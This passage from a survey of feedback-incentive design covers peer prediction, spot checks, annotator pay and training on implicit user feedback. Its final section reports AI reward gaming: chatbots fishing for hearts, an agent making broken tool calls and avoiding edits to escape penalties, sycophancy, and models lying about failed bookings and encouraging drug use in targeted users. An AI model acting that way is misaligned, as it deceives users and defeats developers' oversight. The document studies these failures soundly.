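| Everyone picks the longer answer | 0.10 | 0.50 | Same for both |

A check favours careful reading by 0.20 points, while peer prediction favours the length rule by 0.32. If the designer checks a share q of the items, reading pays the group more only when

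0.30q + 0.18(1 − q) > 0.10q + 0.50(1 − q),

which means that q must exceed 0.32 / 0.52, or about 62%. That leaves out the cost of effort. If a point is worth $20 and reading costs $0.40, the share rises to 65%. With flat pay for unchecked items, the same $20 needs checks on only 10% of items, because nothing is pulling the other way.

Breaking the low-effort equilibrium, so that a single rater gains by reading while all the others follow length, takes even more checking in this example. The lone reader gains 0.20 points on a checked item but loses 0.44 on an unchecked one, because their peer score falls from 0.50 to 0.06. Reading is then worthwhile only if the evaluator checks more than about 69% of items, even before counting the cost of effort. In Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof, a tiny chance of meeting a trusted rater was enough, but only because the lazy raters couldn't do better than a coin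 flip. Giving peer scores less weight reduces the checking needed. At half weight, the 62% falls to 44%, and it reaches zero only when peer scores are removed entirely.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown proved the general version. It holds for any combined scheme whose low-effort equilibrium would exist, and would reward raters more than honesty, if raters didn't mind effort and nobody checked. They showed that a dozen published rules meet this condition. The plain scheme also keeps the stronger guarantee that careful, honest work is a dominant strategy. An earlier study by the same researchers followed a peer-grading system of this kind through three years of a large university class and found it worked well in practice.

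The comparison rests on several assumptions:

- Raters care only about their average reward, and each uses one strategy for all items.
- In the main analysis, the shortcut is free, looks identical to every rater and is unrelated to quality. The researchers say that the results extend to weaker versions.
- The evaluator can make mistakes but isn't biased, and checks every report with the same probability.
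- Trusted judgements are expensive, while the rewards themselves cost the designer nothing.

The last of these suits a class that gives grades better than a company that pays raters. Spot checks also can't settle cases where the choice between two answers is only a matter of taste, and peer prediction was most attractive for those cases.

The comparison also sets a demanding standard for peer prediction, because it requires honesty to be the equilibrium that pays raters most. If the designer only needs honesty to be an equilibrium and is confident that raters will start there, peer prediction can work without any checks, while flat pay still needs them. The choice therefore depends on how likely raters are to find the shortcut together. The candy experiment suggests that small groups who see each other's reports find one quickly, while the box experiment suggests that strangers making one-off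 choices may not.

A design by de Alfaro and colleagues, which Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown discuss, supports honest grading by arranging students in a tree. Staff check only the students at the top, which gives those students a reason to grade carefully. Students in the next layer then have a reason to grade carefully too, because they need to match careful graders, and so on down the tree. Honest grading is the only equilibrium if the checks on the top layer are a strong enough incentive and every student knows which layer they are in.

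### Paying only for what the shortcut doesn't explain

The theorem applies to designers who know nothing about how reports are correlated. A designer who knows the likely shortcuts can use that knowledge. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) proposes paying raters only for agreement beyond what signals that take less effort would produce.

Kong and Schoenebeck give the example of people grading essays, who can look at an essay's length, its writing style or its actual quality. Good essays are usually well written, and graders agree about style much more than about quality. Kong and Schoenebeck use mutual information to measure how much one grader's observations reveal about another's. A grader who looks only at length and style gets almost 99% of the information that a full reading would give, so a rule that rewards all such information gives graders little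 reason to read further. If the rule excludes everything that length and style explain, a full reading is worth 2.8 times as much as looking at length and style alone.

However, the remainder is small. The full reading scores only 0.0115 on this measure, so making it worthwhile in the example requires a payment weight of about 424 on quality, compared with about 0.56 on style. A weight that large turns a small error in estimating the information into a large error in a rater's pay.

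The method also requires information about the signals raters can get with little effort. Kong and Schoenebeck assume that careful raters can tell what a careless one would say, as someone who has read an essay closely also knows whether its grammar is good. Their rule invites raters to report these easier impressions alongside their real judgement. The designer must either know how the signals rank by effort or learn the ranking from a large number of items. At least two raters must also find the full judgement worth their effort, because otherwise there are only shortcut answers to compare.

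Length is an easy case because software can measure it. The designer can sort the pairs by whether the longer answer is labelled A or B, and calculate the deduction for chance agreement separately within each group. Someone who always picks the longer answer then scores zero, because they give the same report on every pair in a group. Two careful readers average 0.17, almost as much as before. When the partner reads, the point value needed to make reading worthwhile falls from $3.33 to about $2.31, because the length rule no longer earns anything against a careful partner.

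Two problems remain. If all the other raters follow length, a rater who reads the answers also scores zero, so following length is still an equilibrium even though it scores zero too. In the fourth version of the candy game, making an equilibrium unattractive kept players out of it without making them honest. Here, at least, the reward for careful reading is clearer. Raters may also switch to a different shortcut. If they all vote for the answer with neater headings, and headings are unrelated to length, the score for agreeing without reading goes back to 0.50. The designer can sort by headings as well, but each added feature leaves fewer pairs in a group for estimating chance agreement.

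Other recent work supports peer prediction in narrower ways. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) measures how well a peer-prediction rule motivates raters by the amount of spot checking that would motivate them equally well. In its simulations, peer prediction had little value when the goal was a low level of effort from everyone, but its relative value rose quickly as the desired effort increased. When all the raters make little effort, each is compared with noisy reports, so the scores hardly distinguish one rater from another. If that holds outside simulations, peer prediction suits conscientious annotators better than those who still need to be persuaded to make an effort.

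*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) scores each rater's ranking of several items by how well its order agrees with other raters' rankings. Honest rankings outscored random ones in its simulations. This is only limited evidence that the method rewards effort, since raters who all ranked chatbot answers by length would also agree far more than raters who ranked them at random.

Even raters who take no shortcuts may have reason to misreport. Most proofs for two-option questions assume that a rater's impression has only two possible values, but real impressions come in degrees. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) finds that rules that are truthful under this assumption generally stop being truthful when raters with finer impressions must still report "high" or "low". A rater with a strong opinion can expect others to share it, but one who finds an item only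 just good enough has much weaker evidence about what others will say and may score better by reporting "low". In preference comparisons, the equivalent case is a pair of nearly equal answers.

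## Paying annotators to compare model outputs

Nearly equal answers are common in preference data. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues estimated how people would split on the pairs in four preference datasets, and in three of them most pairs had no clear favourite. People may also disagree with their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of answers again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden, and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, but 68% is also how often two different careful readers agree in the running example.

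With only two options, raters can also agree by chance or by judging by length or layout, and pay is sometimes too low for the time it takes to read the answers properly. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) describes a study that paid Mechanical Turk workers $0.01 per comparison. At 1.92 minutes per comparison, the median for the lawyers in *JudgmentBench*, a worker would have earned 31 cents an hour. The study admitted only workers with an approval rate of at least 95% and took the majority of three votes, but neither precaution helps much if all three workers skim.

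### How closely choices follow length and layout

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) used an AI model to mark which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, then compared those marks with people's votes. The measure is 0 if a trait doesn't help predict the votes and 1 if people always vote for the answer that shows more of it. In data from Chatbot Arena, more structured formatting scored 0.17, greater length 0.16, factual correctness 0.11 and confident statements 0.10. A score of 0.16 is modest, since always choosing the longer answer would match the votes roughly 58% of the time. But confidence predicted the votes about as well as correctness did. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) also warns that pairwise comparisons tend to favour assertive answers.

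Using expert annotators helps only a little. In MultiPref, a dataset where several people judged each pair, length scored 0.30 and 0.32 for the two sets of expert votes and 0.37 for both sets of non-expert votes.

None of this proves that raters were taking a shortcut, since a longer answer often contains more information. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effects of length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness by having a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, people leaned slightly against the exaggerated feature (a correlation of −0.12), while a strong reward model leaned towards it (+0.36). Across the reward models and AI evaluators tested, the model's choice conflicted with the human majority 39.4%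 of the time.

The reward models may have learned this bias from ordinary human choices. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from their training data, people chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had one, and the answer with more jargon 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues then added training pairs in which the exaggerated answer lost, which reduced how often the models' choices conflicted with the human majority's from 39.4% to 32.5%. Paying for careful reading therefore solves only part of the problem, because careful readers can prefer longer answers for good reasons and a reward model may still learn to favor length itself.

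### A third answer that links the comparisons

Most peer-prediction rules that use several items assume the items are interchangeable. Comparisons often aren't, because someone who learns that A beats B and B beats C can guess that A beats C. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu) bases a payment rule on this connection.

Suppose a chatbot has written three answers to the same prompt. Each rater judges one pair:

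- Ann compares A with B, and her report counts as +1 if she prefers A and −1 if she prefers B.
- Ben compares C with B, and his report counts as +1 if he prefers C.
- Cara compares C with A, and her report counts as +1 if she prefers C.

Ann's payment is

(Ann × Ben) − (Ann × Cara).

The first term is the bonus Ann earns for agreeing with Ben, and the second is the penalty she pays for agreeing with Cara. If Ann finds A better than B, she has some evidence that A is strong and B is weak. She should therefore expect C to do better against B than against A, so Ben is more likely than Cara to report +1.

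Suppose careful readers pick the better of two answers 75% of the time when the two are adjacent in quality, and 90% of the time when one is the best of the three and the other the worst. The average over the three pairs is 80%, as in the running example. Suppose also that all six possible quality rankings are equally likely before anyone reads the answers. Ann has read A and B and thinks A is better.

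| Ben's and Cara's reports | Chance | Ann reports A | Ann reports B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats C, and C beats B | 30% | +2 | −2 |
| B beats C, and C beats A | 11% | −2 | +2 |
| C beats both, or loses to both | 59% | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | | **+0.37** | **−0.37** |

Ann gains when the reports place C between her two answers in the order she reported, and loses when the three reports form a cycle. A rater who guesses averages zero, so reading the answers covers its $0.40 cost if a point is worth more than $1.09 and the other raters are honest. For reading to earn more than following the length rule, a point must be worth about $1.54. The designer can add two points to every payment so that no rater owes money.

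The rule depends on an assumption called strong stochastic transitivity. Under this assumption, if people choose A over B more than half the time and B over C more than half the time, they choose A over C more often than they make either of those choices. The example satisfies it because 90% is more than 75%, and so does the Bradley–Terry model, which most reward models use. Chen and colleagues also assume that no item has an advantage before anyone looks at it, and that the odds don't depend on who makes the comparison.

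Under these conditions, they proved that honesty is a strict equilibrium and that no other equilibrium in which all raters use the same strategy pays more. The only one that pays as much is the one where everyone reverses their verdict. The designer also has to collect the linking comparisons, which can make the set of pairs up to six times as large.

The theorem covers only strategies that turn a rater's own verdict into a report, so it doesn't cover raters who skip the verdict and look at something else. If Ann, Ben and Cara all choose the longer answer, their reports never form a cycle, because answers can always be ranked by length. Each averages 0.67 points, against 0.37 for careful readers. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown's theorem on low-effort signals predicts this weakness, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out effort.

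Chen and colleagues tested the payment rule on real rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 people. They calculated what each person would have earned, averaging over 100 random draws of three sushi and two other people. More than 75% came out ahead with their true rankings, compared with about half when the reports were random. These people were all women aged 30 to 49 who had spent more than five minutes on the task and had mostly grown up in the same part of Japan. They were chosen as a uniform group to fit the theory, although Chen and colleagues report that the rule held up in more mixed groups. Nobody ranked the sushi with this payment in mind, so the test shows that the rule would have rewarded honest rankings, but not that it would have led people to give them.

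All three researchers later worked with Grant Schoenebeck on *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, which rewards agreement between raters' rankings without a penalty term. Rewarding agreement alone is safe if all raters see the same underlying order with random error, because another rater is then more likely to report the same impression than a different one. Unlike *Carrot and Stick*, the method allows some raters to be more accurate than others. The proof that honesty is also the best-paid strategy assumes that raters don't coordinate on an outside ordering of the items, such as the length of chatbot answers.

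Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, put effort back into the problem. Theirs is a principal-agent model, meaning that one party (the developer) pays another (the annotator) whose work it can't fully observe. Annotators choose both how hard to work and whether to report what they find, and the assumptions about preferences match those of reward modelling. Manyika and colleagues define three properties that a payment rule should have:

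- **Uninformed equilibrium incompatibility.** As the name indicates, raters who report without judging should not be in equilibrium. Most peer-prediction rules fail this.
- **ω-Bayes–Nash incentive compatibility.** This belongs to the family of conditions under which a rater does best by being honest when the others are honest.
- **Effort competitiveness.** This concerns whether the rule makes effort worth the annotator's while.

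They propose a rule called Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they "hope to prove" can satisfy all three properties. This is still unproven, but the properties are useful as a list of requirements.

### Checking raters against themselves

Liu and colleagues avoid comparing annotators with one another. They start with the usual practice of having an expert recheck part of an annotator's work. When most pairs are close calls, a careful annotator's choices look much like a careless one's. On three of their four datasets, even an ideal test would need between 100 and 500 rechecked comparisons to tell the two apart reasonably well. If an annotator does 1,000 comparisons a week, the expert would have to redo a few hundred of them, so the company might as well hire the expert to annotate instead.

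Their alternative is to slip some pairs in twice and see whether the annotator makes the same choice. If the annotator judges a share η of pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest, the chance of a consistent answer is

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2,

where δ measures how unstable even careful judgements are. With δ at 0.02, the value in their main bonus calculations, someone who always reads is consistent 99% of the time. Someone who reads 80% of the pairs is consistent 89% of the time, and a coin-flipper 50%. Neither an expert nor a correct answer is needed, and an unusual taste does no harm as long as it is steady.

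How informative the duplicates are depends heavily on δ. The 68% consistency in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would imply a δ of 0.64 if all ten people had read carefully both times. Careful reading would then raise consistency by only 18 percentage points over guessing, instead of 49, and the duplicates would be no more informative than an expert who is right 80% of the time. Liu and colleagues tried larger values of δ, and their method kept its advantage over a wide range. They expect duplicates to help most where preferences are closely divided, but people are probably also more likely to change their minds about those pairs.

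A company can base pay on the result in two ways. A threshold bonus pays a fixed sum if enough duplicates match, say 45 of 50. A linear scheme pays in proportion to the share that match. Both fall short of what the company could achieve if it saw effort directly, because annotators who dislike risk need compensation for uncertain pay. As the number of duplicates, n, grows, the shortfall shrinks as slowly with a threshold bonus as it does with golden questions. Liu and colleagues proved that it shrinks in proportion to 1/n under the linear scheme, so quadrupling n cuts it by three quarters, compared with somewhat more than half under a threshold bonus. They also proved that no scheme can shrink it faster than 1/n.

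An annotator who is safely above a pass mark gains almost nothing by taking more care, whereas the linear scheme pays the same for each extra bit of care. The linear scheme is therefore the better default when effort can vary smoothly, but the result concerns how fast the shortfall shrinks and doesn't show which scheme is cheaper for a small n.

The model has a serious gap, though, because it assumes that careless annotators choose at random. An annotator who always picks the longer answer will choose the same one both times and collect the full bonus without reading either. An annotator who recognises the duplicate and remembers their first choice, or who asks a chatbot that picks the same answer twice, will also collect it. Duplicates catch random clicking but not these strategies, so a designer still needs golden questions in which the shorter answer is clearly better. *Tracing How Annotators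 Think* (2025) proposes recording how annotators read the two answers as well as which one they choose. This might reveal someone who never looked at the second answer, but paying annotators based on their reading records would mostly reward them for scrolling slowly.

The evidence for all these schemes is thin on what matters to an employer, which is how annotators behave when paid this way. Liu and colleagues have theorems and numerical simulations calibrated to real datasets, Chen and colleagues have theorems and recalculated payments, and Manyika and colleagues have a model. None of them tested the proposed rule by paying annotators under it. The closest experiments with real money are by Baillon and colleagues, who rewarded participants based on other people's reports, but the tasks involved boxes of coloured balls and breaches of Covid-19 guidance, not chatbot answers.

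### When there is no preference to report

All these schemes assume that an attentive rater has a preference. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that attentive raters often have none. It draws on decades of survey research, beginning with Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people answered the same political question almost at random when asked again months later. Survey researchers call such responses non-attitudes, and people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

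Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same inconsistency in PRISM, where people score chatbot replies from 0 to 100, and PluriHarms, where they score how harmful a prompt is on the same scale. When one person rated two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of the same request.

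In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt and reply were identical both times. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 were non-attitudes, meaning the content gave people little to have a view about. They classed another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever stands out. For example, one person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it looked balanced the first time and evasive the second. This sorting takes interpretation, and 44 cases is a small sample.

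The inconsistency in PluriHarms did not average out across annotators. The more consistent half rated harm 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Filtering out the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

That is a large change for what looks like a routine cleaning step, but it doesn't show that the filtered labels are better. Removing annotators at random would also flip some close majorities. Someone who scores almost everything at 100 will look very consistent, whether or not they think about it, which could explain part of the link between consistency and high harm ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. They also accept that choosing between two concrete answers of clearly different quality is easier than scoring harm, and that many such choices probably reflect stable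 preferences.

A bonus can't create a preference that a rater doesn't have. A rater who reads both answers and still has no view is no more likely to win the bonus than one who read neither, so even a very large bonus doesn't make reading worthwhile. A larger bonus does give this rater more reason to find some rule for answering. If the bonus depends on answering duplicate comparisons consistently, the rater might remember their earlier choice. If it depends on agreeing with other raters, they might choose by length. Either rule makes the data look reliable even though the rater has no preference.

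It makes more sense to let raters say they have no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey results shift dramatically when people can answer "I don't know". A rater who wants to save effort would report no preference every time if it paid as well as choosing an output, so the designer should include pairs with a clear winner and withhold the bonus from anyone who reports no preference on those.

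Clearer instructions can also help, up to a point. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports three studies in which training people, rewording the question or showing them extra information significantly changed the preferences they expressed. A better question will fix a disagreement that arises because one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting. But if neither rater had a view to start with, their answers will just reflect the instructions.

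### Rewarding agreement when people really differ

Like any rule that pays for agreement, the one in *Carrot and Stick* is open to the objection that it teaches people with minority views to hide them. Chen and colleagues give the example of ranking a phone's features, where early adopters want innovation and late adopters want stability and a low price. Suppose 70% of raters hold one view, 30% hold the reverse, and the three-answer example otherwise stays the same. A rater who knows they are in the minority then averages −0.15 points for an honest report and +0.15 for a false one.

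One reply is that much disagreement arises because judging is hard. In those cases, a rater who prefers the shorter answer has no reason to think that most people would disagree, so honesty is still the better strategy. This reply works for questions such as which summary is more accurate, but it fails for politics, humour or tone, where people often know that their taste is unusual.

A designer could instead score people against others like them. Chen and colleagues have a version of their rule for social networks that rewards people for agreeing with a friend and penalises them for agreeing with a non-friend. They tried it on records of 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm. If everyone had truthfully reported whether they listened to Lady Gaga, 76% would have earned a positive amount, even though only 32% were listeners. To use this for chatbot answers, the developer would have to know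 which raters have similar tastes. It would also have to keep raters from learning which group they were in, because each group could otherwise settle on its own stock answer.

A third possibility is to repeat some comparisons and reward annotators for answering consistently, whatever their opinion, which doesn't require other people's reports. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) uses a payment rule from auction theory that charges people for the loss their reports cause everyone else by changing the outcome. It proves that people gain little by misreporting if they each answer enough comparisons. However, the rule relies on people caring about the outcome, and a hired annotator may never use the model.

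The simplest option is to pay annotators a flat rate and ask for their personal opinion. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes instructions of this kind for the Community Alignment dataset, whose 3,603 annotators were told to rely solely on their own opinion and preferences. Flat pay gives annotators no reason to hide their views, but it also gives them no reason to read carefully, so a designer would have to add golden questions on undisputed matters.

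Which of these replies is good enough depends on why the developer is asking annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for them: extending the designers' judgement, providing evidence about some fact, or having authority over what the model should do. When annotators apply the company's written guidelines, nothing of value is lost if they set aside their personal tastes, and spot checks against a trusted evaluator work well. When they provide evidence, a lone dissenter may have noticed an error that everyone else missed, so the designer should look at disagreements before averaging the ratings. If annotators are there because people like them deserve a say, a payment that leads them to report someone else's opinion defeats the purpose of asking, even if the resulting reward model represents the majority accurately.

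## Learning from what users do with a model's output

A developer can sometimes get ordinary people's opinions without hiring them. Implicit feedback, such as a doctor's corrections to a drafted note, comes from people who use a model for their own work and so already have a reason to judge well. A programmer who keeps a suggested function earns nothing by agreeing with other people, so there is no bonus to game. A bribe to approve bad code would have to be large enough to make up for the trouble the code would cause the programmer.

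The effort condition still applies, with the user's time in place of the designer's money. Suppose a programmer needs 20 seconds to read a suggested line, and a wrong decision about it leads to ten minutes of debugging. Reading is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a right decision by more than 20/600, or about 3 percentage points, which is easy to achieve. But if the programmer can run the code immediately and undo a bad suggestion in 15 seconds, reading takes longer than fixing the mistake it might prevent. A sensible programmer then accepts the line before checking whether it is right, so the acceptance shows only that the line looked worth trying.

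Silence is harder to interpret. Someone who ignores a suggestion may dislike it or may never have looked at it. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer and leaves may have found what they needed or given up. Some errors surface weeks later, when the user no longer connects them with the model. Users also have little reason to look for errors that a colleague will have to fix.

### What each signal reveals

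| Signal | Cost of faking it | What an honest one reveals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs or heart | One click | Whether the answer pleased the user at the time | Few people click |
| Accept or reject | A keystroke, and another to undo it | Whether the output looked worth trying | It may fail a minute later |
| Edit | Writing the change | What the user wanted instead | The user may know things the model doesn't |
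| Later survival | Leaving the output in real work | Whether it was good enough to keep | Perhaps nobody looked at it again |
| Return visit | Coming back on later days | Whether the whole product is useful | It can't be traced to one answer |

The signals that cost most to fake tend to arrive late and to say little about any single output. Edits are the most detailed, and return visits the least. (An organised group with automated accounts can fake even return visits cheaply, which is a separate problem.)

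Signals that are easy to collect carry some information about ones that are harder to collect. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) compared reactions to Meta's chatbot on a user's first day with whether that user was still active in the second week. Users whose share of heart reactions was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of returning. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and the same difference in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These associations are small. For someone with a 30% chance of returning, 8% higher odds means a 31.6% chance. The analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but people who already like chatbots may be more likely both to send hearts and to return.

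### Comparing two completions inside a code editor

Most implicit feedback concerns one output at a time, so it doesn't show whether the user would have preferred another. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an extension of the same name for the code editor Visual Studio Code, which turns accepting a completion into a choice between two models. It shows both models' completions, one above the other, where the programmer is typing. Pressing tab inserts the upper one, pressing shift and tab inserts the lower one, and continuing to type rejects both. Users get free access to the models but are not paid.

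The software waits until both completions are ready before showing them, so a faster model can't win votes by appearing first. It also randomises which one is on top. This keeps habitual tab-pressing from favouring a particular model, but those votes still dilute the careful ones, just as coin-flipping does.

Over three months, the extension served more than 4.5 million suggestions and collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users, or about one vote per 390 suggestions and seven per user. The median vote came 7 seconds after the completions appeared, which Chi and colleagues take as a sign that people considered both. Seven seconds is enough time to skim two short pieces of code, but not to test them.

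Users were also less likely to accept either completion when they had to wait longer. Chi and colleagues therefore made the software choose fast pairs of models more often, while still covering the other pairs. This cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds.

The resulting ranking of ten models correlated at 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's ranking for coding questions, but at 0.1 or less with most fixed coding tests. The type of task explains part of the difference. When Chi and colleagues compared work on websites and servers with algorithm problems, 28 of the 90 possible win rates between models differed substantially. Only 6 did when they compared Python with other programming languages. This is good evidence that feedback from real work contains information that test questions miss, although it doesn't show that the programmers' choices were correct.

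### Training on hearts and on surviving code

Copilot Arena used its votes to rank models, while Meta and Cursor have used feedback from live products to train them. Meta started with heart reactions, which users attach to about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million messages to predict whether a message would get a heart. They labelled every message without a heart as 0, so a message that satisfied a user who never sends hearts got the same label as one that annoyed a user.

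Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the actual rate of hearts. Han and colleagues then trained new versions on a mixture of rewards, with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, 0.3 on safety and either 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the lower weight on predicted hearts raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the higher weight raised it by 28%. If the starting rate was about 0.1%, the larger gain amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. Both versions scored lower on helpfulness and safety, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone.

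Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, Composer, that writes and edits code on request. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the company now trains Composer on live use, as it had already done with Tab, another of its models. Cursor records how users respond to the current version, converts the responses into rewards, adjusts the model and tests it. If the tests show no serious decline, Cursor releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the feedback concerns the version in training or one very close to it.

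In a live comparison, the agent's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These measures are better than acceptance alone because they reflect what happened after users tried the code. But the new version was also 10.3% faster, and the speed alone may have pleased users. Jackson and colleagues also give no sample size or margin of error. GitHub, too, uses reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for the Copilot model that predicts a programmer's next edit.

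### Edits and follow-up messages

An edit is valuable feedback because a person with a stake in the result has written down what the model should have produced, but it may draw on information the model never had. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 medical notes that an AI system had drafted from recorded appointments and clinicians had then edited. An estimated 45% or more contained at least one edit that the model's input didn't support. These edits weren't necessarily wrong, since the clinicians may have examined the patient or seen a test result that the model never received. But a model trained to reproduce such additions learns to supply facts it has no way of knowing.

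Because real edited notes are private, Jeong and colleagues tested the effect on simulated edits. They had three small models draft hospital discharge summaries from public, anonymised records, and a larger model revise each draft to match a clinician's summary of the same stay. Training on the raw revisions made the small models include more of what clinicians include, but also make more unsupported claims. One model's accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a scale from 1 to 5.

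Undoing the unsupported edits before training kept much of the gain and largely prevented the damage. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients, and in eight cases they found the untrained model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on unfiltered edits. After filtering, the trained model's summary was as well supported or better in nine. The filter was a language model, and its labels for whether an edit had support matched clinicians' judgments in about 78% of the cases checked for one of the three models. When it had to distinguish general improvements from personal taste, its labels matched experts' only 52% of the time.

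Edits that reflect a user's taste matter because the next user may not share it. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) points out that the people who use a trained model can differ from those whose edits trained it. Edits that the model's input doesn't support are still useful to a designer. If clinicians keep adding the same fact by hand, the model should probably receive it as input.

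Chatbot users rarely edit an answer, but they often reply to it. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, propose a way to learn from these replies without a separate reward model. They show the model the user's next message and measure how this changes the probability of each word in the answer it followed. The score for a word is

ln(probability with the follow-up / probability without it).

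Suppose a user asks for only "yes" or "no", gets a full sentence and complains. If seeing the complaint lowers the model's probability for each word after "yes" from 60% to 6%, each of those words scores ln(0.1), or −2.3, and training makes them less likely. An irrelevant follow-up should barely change the probabilities, so it should have little effect on training.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 real conversations. Most scores on standard tests rose a little. One model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. A smaller model gained more on that test, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its score on a set of hard mathematics and coding questions fell from 9.0% to 7.8%.

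Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, had less success with similar conversations. They asked a stronger model to rewrite answers that users had complained about, either from scratch or with the complaint in view, and trained two smaller models on the results. With conversations from WildChat, a collection of everyday chatbot use, showing the stronger model the complaint improved both smaller models' scores on 80 short questions, in one case from 6.38 to 6.86 out of 10. It lowered both models' scores on longer, more complex requests, and the other model's score fell from 51.7 to 31.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to guess at unspoken wishes may make a model follow clear instructions less closely.

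They also found that users seldom praise an answer, and that praise can be misleading. In conversations from Chatbot Arena, many of the prompts that led to praise came from people who were trying to make the model break its safety rules and encouraged it when it did. Feedback was also hard to find. When GPT-4o-mini labelled whole conversations, it identified only 36% of the messages that contained feedback.

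The two studies used different models, methods and tests, so they don't show which difference explains the results. Learning from conversations evidently can work, but success depends on how the developer interprets each reply. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) notes that one reply may call for several changes that apply in different situations, or may give no reliable basis for any. For instance, a request for a shorter answer may apply only to that question. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports clear gains when it measures results user by user, which partly avoids the problem of differing tastes. But its experiments used a fixed set of conversations, so they didn't test what happens when a model keeps changing in response to its own users.

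### How a model can game honest users

Once feedback becomes a reward, training can teach a model to earn it in ways users never intended. Meta's users often sent a heart to end a conversation warmly. When training put too much weight on predicted hearts, the model began adding goodbyes such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Even if every heart in the data was sincere, the model would still have learned to prompt for hearts instead of giving better answers.

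Composer exploited gaps in what Cursor counted. The agent calls tools, such as one that reads a file, and Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call. On tasks where it was likely to fail, Composer learned to make a broken call because this avoided a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the rate of edits had fallen sharply and changed the reward.

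Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make gaming easier to catch, since people with work to finish won't put up with a useless agent. That is plausible for code that fails to run, but users may like a sycophantic model, as OpenAI found with an update to GPT-4o. Each change in that update, including the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive user results.

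The live test was a weak check because it relied on much the same immediate approval that the thumbs data had rewarded. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when user tests look good.

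A model can also treat users differently, which makes gaming harder to see in averages. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down from simulated users in four settings. In one, users disliked hearing that a ticket booking had failed because of a system error, so the chatbot learned to claim it had succeeded. In another, some users of a therapy chatbot approved when it encouraged harmful habits such as drug use.

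When only 2% of the therapy users rewarded this encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged only them. Treating everyone alike would have lost it approval from one group or the other. Tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no change from the original model.

The safeguards that Williams and colleagues tried were only partly effective. Mixing in standard safety data, even as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved scores on the safety tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying about whether a booking had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to talk people out of booking.

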